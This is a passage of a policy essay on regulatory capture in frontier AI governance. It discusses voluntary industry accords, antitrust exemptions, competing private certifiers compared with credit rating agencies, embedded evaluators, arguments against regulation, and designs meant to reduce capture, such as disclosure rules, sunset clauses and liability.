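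Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

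Zuckerberg and Huang signed this accord after opposing a regulator with government backing. Executives might do this because they hoped a voluntary promise would reduce pressure for a law, or because they thought companies could do the job better. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves some questions unanswered.

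The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord could therefore lead to a wider forum than the Standards Authority, and companies that wanted weak standards would have more influence in that forum.

### Should the companies get an antitrust exemption?

The companies' best argument for working together is that a company that is more careful than its rivals loses business to them. In a hypothetical case, two developers could each wait a month to run more safety tests. The tests are worth $50 million to each company because they reduce the risk of a damaging accident. A developer that waits alone loses $100 million as customers switch to its rival, so neither waits. If both wait, each loses only $20 million, which is less than the tests are worth. But companies that can agree to wait for safety tests can also agree to delay a product just because it would compete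 with products they already sell.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, are associated with an effort to give AI companies a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. The effort became more important in September, when the leading companies began to discuss slowing down.

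A 2004 law already protects standards bodies in antitrust suits if they notify the government of their work. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. The law does not protect companies that take part in a standards body, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages.

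Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so it has its own reasons to object. Gomez did not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but he objected to who would write them.

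Courts already tolerate reasonable safety standards, so the companies would need an antitrust exemption mainly for agreements to slow down, the kind Hovenkamp trusts least. A carefully written exemption could cover shared tests and warnings about dangerous behaviour but exclude prices, hiring and release dates. That would do little for a company that wanted to coordinate a slowdown. Congress could also exempt slowdown agreements, but it would be safer to require the companies to get a public official's approval for each one first.

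Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, makes a different case for private standards. AI companies, he argues, already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing more than a regulator under the White House's control. His argument depends on that independence, but three companies that fund a body and choose its first leaders may find it hard to make the body independent of them.

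### Letting private regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

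Ball proposes a voluntary system of private certifiers instead of a state agency. A developer that met a licensed certifier's safety standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned | Regulatory markets | Ball's certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules? | FINRA, with SEC approval | The Authority | Competing private regulators | Competing private certifiers |
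| Do firms have to take part? | Yes, in most cases | Undecided | Yes | No, but they gain legal protection if they do |
| Who oversees the private body? | The SEC | Nobody in government | The government, which sets the required results | The government, which licenses certifiers |

Competition among certifiers would make it harder for one group of incumbents to block a newcomer. If one certifier rejected a new safety method, the developer could take it to another. Hydrolevel had no such option, because the states had adopted only one code.

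Developers may also use this freedom to find the most lenient certifier. Suppose a strict certifier would cost a developer $30 million in fees and delays, and a lenient one $5 million. If both offer the same protection from lawsuits, the developer saves $25 million by choosing the lenient one, and the strict certifier has to relax its standards or lose business.

The threat of losing its licence might keep a certifier honest, but more competition can weaken that threat by making the licence less valuable. Suppose a certifier's licence is worth $40 million in future profits, and a client worth $5 million threatens to leave unless the certifier overlooks a failed test. The certifier should refuse if it thinks the government has more than a 12.5 percent chance of catching it, since 12.5 percent of $40 million is $5 million. If competition cut the licence's value to $20 million, that chance would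 have to exceed 25 percent.

Too little competition, on the other hand, can make a government reluctant to punish a firm. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained to audit the biggest companies. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 that it had sold illegal tax shelters, prosecutors agreed not to put it on trial, partly because they feared losing another auditor. A government might be just as reluctant to close one of only two AI certifiers.

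Protection from lawsuits makes the certifier's standards matter even more. If a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, a developer that would have to pay for the harm has good reason to spend $5 million on a precaution that halves the risk. A developer with full protection has no such reason unless its certifier requires the precaution. Ball would not protect developers that act recklessly or deceive their certifier, but ordinary carelessness could still go unpunished.

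### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the debt. American regulators also started to rely on approved agencies' ratings, for example to decide how much capital a financial firm needed. Issuers therefore needed a good rating and could choose who provided it, much as a developer would choose its certifier.

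Moody's gave its highest rating to almost 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received this rating in 2006. Poor forecasting explains some of the errors, since house prices fell further than almost anyone expected, but agencies also knew that banks could take their business elsewhere.

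In 2011 Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn used the growth of Fitch, the third-largest rating agency, to test how competition affects ratings. In industries where Fitch gained more of the market, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues argued in 2015 that differences between industries explained the pattern. The type of competitor may matter more than the number of competitors. In 2014 Han Xia found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to cover the same companies.

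Credit ratings are in some ways easier to check than AI safety. Thousands of borrowers default over the years, so researchers can eventually see which agencies were too generous. But several years without a disaster would prove little about the safety of frontier models or nuclear reactors. If a government planned to judge certifiers by results, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, it would need to measure something more frequent than catastrophes, such as how often outside testers can break a certified model's safeguards.

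The best-supported safeguard is to stop companies from choosing their own examiners. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much random assignment contributed. In 2010 Congress asked the SEC to consider a similar system for credit ratings of complex securities, but the SEC never adopted it.

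Randomly assigning certifiers to developers would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. As a compromise, developers could choose their certifier, and the government could pick a second one to repeat some of the tests. A law could also give developers a reason to avoid the least demanding certifier by cancelling the legal protection of every developer whose certifier lost its licence for leniency.

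### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some outside evaluators access, though no law requires it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

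In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication, so a critical report finished before a model's release might not appear until afterwards.

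METR's first assessment under the Anthropic arrangement came out on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason and also a commercial one, and readers cannot tell which mattered more without seeing the evidence. METR was still able to disclose that the redactions were extensive and that Anthropic's August risk report had, in its view, understated the acceleration.

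## Whether the risk of capture counts against regulation, and designs that reduce it

Whether the risk of capture justifies leaving frontier AI unregulated depends on how likely companies and officials are to bend safety rules to their own ends, how much harm the distorted rules would do, and what would happen without any rules.

### The argument against regulating

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that AI could endanger humanity and still opposes giving governments more control over it. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute reach similar conclusions for partly different reasons. Together their case runs roughly as follows:

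1. Officials respond to elections, to rivalry with other countries and to well-organised groups.
2. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born. They cannot vote, so officials have little reason to protect them.
3. Large developers and threatened professions have strong reasons to influence the rules.
4. A power that legislators create for safety will therefore probably end up serving other purposes.
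5. People can correct the harms of AI as they appear, whereas a bad rule may last for decades.
6. Governments should therefore not regulate frontier AI in advance.

Tabarrok's evidence for the fourth premise is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Environmentalists wanted the law, but Tabarrok says it now holds back clean energy because it has exemptions for oil and gas and none for solar or wind farms. He expects AI safety campaigns to backfire in the same way. When Sam Altman testified in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

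In Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, Cochrane points out that early aeroplanes were dangerous, yet no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. He wants anyone who proposes a rule to identify a market failure and show that the rule would fix it. If officials had to approve chatbots, he expects they would use that power for censorship, starting with questions about who won the 2020 election. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* quotes him arguing that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, regulators can't either. R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* cites Thierer's example of the internet, which grew up without what he calls a "Federal Internet Agency". Thierer testified to Congress that European-style rules treat entrepreneurs as guilty until proven innocent and fall hardest on small firms.

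The second premise is too strong. One reader pointed out to Tabarrok that the Commerce Department had just given a senior safety job to Paul Christiano, a researcher known for worrying about this kind of risk. Another asked why anyone would trust companies with the distant future instead. Tabarrok replied that companies look ahead because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn. A farmer about to retire won't ruin his soil, since a buyer would then pay less for the farm. But the price of the farm does not reflect damage to the neighbours' wells unless the law makes the farmer pay for it. A developer is in the same position if its model harms people who never bought it, which is the market failure Cochrane asks to be shown. Tabarrok accepts that such effects could be large.

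The fifth premise is the most important. An air crash kills the people on board, investigators find the cause, and the next aircraft is safer. An engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone learned anything. Cochrane's history of technology could hardly include a disaster that ended civilisation, because nobody would have been left to write it. This doesn't make such a disaster likely, but it makes past success at learning from mistakes weak evidence about mistakes too large to recover from.

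Governments could also do irreversible harm. In a LessWrong discussion of Tabarrok's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo warned that very strict regulation could lead to totalitarianism, or leave AI to governments that are worse than companies at making it safe. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI, lists some ways this could begin, such as a powerful regulator ordering companies to build backdoors into their models or punishing companies that fall out of political favour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied to Ngo that regulation often goes wrong but that not regulating was even more dangerous. He compared it to operating on a patient who would probably die without surgery. By this reasoning, the case for regulation depends on how dangerous unregulated AI would be, which cannot be determined from the theory of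 capture.

### Compared with what?

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach to policy, which condemns an existing arrangement for falling short of an ideal one. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his alternative, which is to compare real institutions with each other. Demsetz was mainly criticising economists who found a flaw in a market and assumed that a government would correct it, but his advice applies equally to people who conclude from a regulator's flaws that things would go better without it.

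Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, similarly notices that commentators who accept that AI could cause mass deaths, and that narrow rules to prevent this would be justified, oppose narrow bills when they are introduced. A bill that has been through a legislature will nearly always look worse than one that nobody has had to negotiate.

The export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026 that an unregulated market is no longer the real alternative to licensing in the United States. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, published by the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) thinks an "FDA for AI" would be a mistake. But he concludes that the White House's informal reviews may be worse, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds and under congressional supervision. He wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits. The Foundation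 for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. Neither critic supports licensing, but both now compare it with something other than an unregulated market.

The R Street Institute prefers private governance and warns that public rules crowd it out. Private governance is also a real alternative, but private standards bodies can serve insiders too. For example, a competitor of Hydrolevel used a boiler safety committee against the company.

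The absence of a rule may also result from industry influence. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a private call in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The call is evidence that he tried to influence policy, but it doesn't show that he succeeded or that the public needed a regulator. Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that no company opposes. Still, someone who suspects capture whenever a strict rule suits large companies should be equally suspicious when the lack of a rule suits them.

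Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because innovation is rapid, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Dickinson cites these reasons as part of a case for legal restraint, while Metcalf asks for caution and examines proposals for reducing the problem. The same three conditions would also help companies weaken rules. A developer that knows more than its regulator can use that knowledge to argue for a test that only it can pass, or for no test at all.

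### How much capture is too much?

Let q be the chance that companies capture a rule, B the yearly benefit to the public if the rule works, L the yearly loss if companies capture it, and C the yearly cost of running it. The rule is worth having if:

(1 − q)B > qL + C

Solving for q gives the highest chance of capture at which the rule still pays:

q < (B − C)/(B + L)

A hypothetical licensing rule would halve the yearly risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion and would cost $1 billion a year to run. If the largest developers captured it, high prices and lost competition would cost the public $6 billion a year.

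| Yearly risk of disaster without the rule | Benefit if the rule works | Highest acceptable chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 billion | None, because the rule costs more than it brings |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | $50 billion | 88% |

Someone who thinks capture has an even chance of happening should reject this rule if the risk is 1 in 1,000 and support it if the risk is 1 in 100. A reader can therefore agree with everything Tabarrok observes about governments and still want them to regulate.

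The highest acceptable chance of capture also depends on the loss from capture, L, which is negative if a captured rule still does some good. Carpenter and Moss suspect this is often true. A captured licence that still brought $2 billion a year in benefits would be worth its $1 billion cost even if capture were certain. But if Ngo is right that a captured rule could increase the danger as much as a good one reduces it, L is as large as B, and the highest acceptable chance in the bottom row falls from 88 to 49 percent.

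A weak rule can also be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, perhaps because the developer leaves safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both produce better safety and performance than no regulation. The result is mathematical and has no data behind it, but it is a reason to watch for rules that cover only the specialist, since developers have often asked legislators to regulate uses of AI instead of models.

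The effects of regulation can also be measured in lives. In the LessWrong discussion, Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7 percent of people die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay. Barnett doubted that a pause would reduce the risk that much, while Kokotajlo thought a well-timed one would reduce it by far more.

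The chance of capture depends partly on how legislators write the rule. With a disaster risk of 1 in 1,000 and a 50 percent chance of capture, the licence would cost the public an average of $1.5 billion a year. If extra safeguards cost $300 million and cut the chance of capture to 30 percent, the same licence would benefit the public by $400 million.

A milder rule might do better still. A disclosure law might bring the public only $2 billion a year if it worked, but it might also cost just $100 million a year to run and lose the public $500 million a year if companies captured it. With a 50 percent chance of capture, its expected net benefit would be $650 million a year. If the chance of capture were only 10 percent for either rule, the licence would be worth $2.9 billion and the disclosure law $1.65 billion. The case for milder rules is therefore stronger when legislators think the regulator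 is likely to be captured.

These figures are invented, and nobody can measure q with any precision. But there is some evidence about which designs reduce it.

### Information instead of permission

If a developer only has to publish information, officials cannot hold up its product by withholding approval, so they have much less to offer a competitor or threaten the developer with. Kokotajlo would require companies to publish what their internal systems can do and their reasons for believing that the systems will behave as intended, so that outsiders could see if the reasons were poor. California's SB 53 already requires some of this from large developers.

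The evidence that disclosure changes behaviour is mixed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 percent. But in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader traced the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak and found no benefit from the grades.

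A diner who sees a restaurant's bad hygiene grade can eat somewhere else. People can't opt out in the same way from harm that a stranger might do with an AI model, so disclosure protects them only if customers, investors, courts or legislators act on it. A company can also publish an alarming report and release the model anyway.

### Narrow mandates that expire

Dean Ball feared that an AI safety agency without enough to do would start to interfere in schools. A statute could prevent this by listing the dangers the agency may consider, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and forbidding it to use its powers for anything else. An expiry date would also help, because incumbents who benefit from an outdated rule usually only need to block its repeal, but if the rule expires they have to persuade a new legislature to renew it.

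Expiry dates also help whoever would gain from having no rule. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, until Congress let the programme expire in July 2023. The chemicals were still as dangerous, but the department could no longer inspect the plants or enforce the security standards.

Legislators may also like temporary laws because renewals help them raise money. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each deadline gave companies another reason to lobby and legislators another chance to collect donations, as Fred McChesney's theory of rent extraction would predict.

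*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, recommends avoiding heavy rules for now while building the government's capacity to regulate if necessary. That suggests putting an expiry date on restrictions but not on the agency's staff and laboratories, because few specialists would join an office that might close in three years.

### Regulating firms instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold to a computing threshold. It could be set at, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which would spare small firms the cost of compliance. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

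A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to deal with this tactic in banking and employment law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. But if many smaller firms could build models that help people make biological weapons, a law for the largest spenders would miss most of them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem.

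Companies can lobby over a spending threshold just as they can over a computing threshold. In 2015 the head of Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress to raise the $50 billion asset threshold for stricter bank supervision. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018. The bank had grown to about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. Its managers had taken foolish risks with interest rates, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the lighter approach after 2018 had made supervision less effective.

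### Published criteria and access to a court

*Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a LessWrong post, argues that precise rules leave less room for informal influence than broad standards, which officials have to interpret. Secret criteria also let officials treat similar companies differently. Kristian Stout warns in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified benchmarks could turn a voluntary review into a barrier that favours incumbents.

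The telephone cases are the best evidence for this design, since a court ruling and later published standards opened AT&T's network to competitors' devices. But the maker of the Hush-A-Phone waited almost eight years to win. An AI law would have to give companies a hearing within days, before a judge who could examine classified evidence in private.

Large companies are also better at using courts than their critics. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a company with good lawyers has a better chance of overturning a rule it dislikes. Many scholars fear that judicial review makes agencies too slow to act, although Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found little evidence in 2010 that procedures had seriously delayed federal rules.

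Precise criteria may also become outdated, or help developers pass a test without making a model safer. An agency could publish the dangers it tests for and the result that would lead it to object, while keeping the test questions secret.

### Paying experts and limiting where they go next

An agency that employs its own specialists depends less on what companies tell it. Lawfare questions whether the Commerce Department's testing centre has the resources to review every model that might arrive during a 90-day window. Hiring more reviewers can help a great deal when they are scarce, as it did at the FDA.

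Low pay is a large part of why agencies struggle to keep staff. About a third of the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission left between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress allowed the agency to pay more than the ordinary civil service scale. An AI agency would need at least as much freedom to set pay. Higher pay also makes a future job in industry less tempting, so companies would have to offer more to buy a regulator's silence. But it doesn't help when an official sincerely shares the industry's outlook.

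The other remedy is to restrict which jobs officials can take when they leave. Officials care about such limits. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied a federal restriction that applies only to employees above a certain salary. They estimated that about a third of regulators at the agencies with the most power over well-paid industries gave up around 5 percent of their potential pay to stay below that threshold.

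Limits on moving from an agency to industry make it harder to hire experts. A researcher might earn $200,000 a year testing models for the government and expect to move to an AI company after three years for $600,000 a year. A two-year ban on working for AI companies would cost her $800,000 if she could earn only her government salary elsewhere. To make up for this, the agency would have to pay her about $267,000 more in each of her three years, more than doubling her salary. Without that money, the agency would probably hire people whom AI companies do not want.

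A narrower limit would have fewer drawbacks. Former testers could be allowed to join a developer but not to lobby their old colleagues, and current testers could stop reviewing a company's models as soon as they discuss a job there. The study of patent examiners suggests that this would solve only part of the problem, because examiners were also lenient towards firms that were only potential employers. A second team could repeat some of the tests, which would help with those cases without stopping anyone from changing jobs.

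### Giving outsiders a seat

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed bringing a public-interest group into the relationship between regulator and company. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations, and have the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. A company that won over the regulator would have to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for this role, so that another could replace one that became too friendly with the industry.

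Many American states similarly pay an official consumer advocate to argue against electricity companies' requests for higher prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators allowed electricity companies lower returns where such an advocate existed. California also makes utilities pay the costs of outside groups that contribute usefully to its decisions. These payments address the problem Wendy Wagner described, in which companies submit more technical material than a charity can afford to read.

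Electricity customers nearly all want lower bills, so they are easier to represent than the public is on AI. A group worried about extinction and a group worried about discrimination might ask for incompatible rules. Some possible representatives also receive money from AI companies or their investors, so funding for the role would have to come from a levy that the companies do not control. A group that sees everything the regulator sees would also learn trade secrets and, in some cases, details of how to misuse a model. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, and companies could cite that risk to argue for excluding outsiders altogether.

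### Leaving it to the courts

If the law made developers pay for the harm they cause, there would be no licence to compete for and no agency to capture. Judges hear many kinds of case and seldom hope to work for the companies that appear before them. A small developer would pay only if it caused harm.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $20 billion whose model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage imposes an expected cost of $10 billion on others, but its own expected loss is at most $200 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $500 million to halve the risk, although doing so would be worth $5 billion to the public. Compulsory insurance would give victims more money, but insurers also limit what they will cover.

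Victims must also prove who harmed them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for many of the harms that could arise when large numbers of AI systems interact, because those harms would be hard to attribute to anyone.

An industry can also ask legislators for protection from lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies have to pay after an accident, and in 2024 Congress extended it to 2065. An industry governed by liability thus has no agency to capture, but it can still influence the legislature.

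Liability also discourages disclosure. An engineer's memo about a dangerous model could become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write it. In November 2026, the White House task force proposed protecting companies that report problems promptly. This encourages companies to be open but reduces what they would pay for being careless. A law could avoid most of this conflict by keeping the reports out of court while letting victims use other evidence to sue over the same events.

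### Whether to create a new agency

*Designing a New Digital Regulator*, from the Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics, collects more than 20 proposals and studies about a new federal agency for AI and the technology industry. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue for such an agency by comparing American technology policy to badly maintained software. They say the government keeps patching it with laws written for other purposes, such as export controls, and each patch makes the next one harder. The agency they propose would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

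An agency with such a broad remit would deal with cloud providers, app developers and AI companies, which want different things and might limit one another's influence. An agency that dealt with five frontier developers would hear mostly from those five. The broader agency could also move specialists between subjects as needed.

Ball draws the opposite conclusion from the same breadth, arguing that a central regulator would give every group that feels threatened by AI a single place to lobby. Doctors or lawyers could ask it to require that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with their work. Such a rule would protect their incomes, and the agency could describe it as a safety measure. The AI Now Institute also notes a practical difficulty, which is that Congress would have to define the agency's jurisdiction and perhaps move responsibilities from existing agencies, which already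 apply consumer protection law to AI and advise on its use in medical devices.

It is also unclear how much independence Congress can still give an agency. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) ask whether a commission or a single director would work better, given the legal challenges to *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that protected commissioners from dismissal for political reasons. If a president can dismiss commissioners at will, a commission offers less protection. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that federal policy has already changed quickly, with one president revoking another's order on AI.

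An agency's powers probably matter more than whether it is new. An agency that can only collect reports and test models has little to offer an incumbent, and a hostile president could do less damage with it than with one that can block a release. Congress could create the more limited agency now and decide whether to add the power to block releases after seeing the test results. However, the tests might reveal an urgent danger before Congress is ready to act. The government would then probably use export controls again, so it would make sense for Congress to require published reasons, a time limit and court review for their use now.
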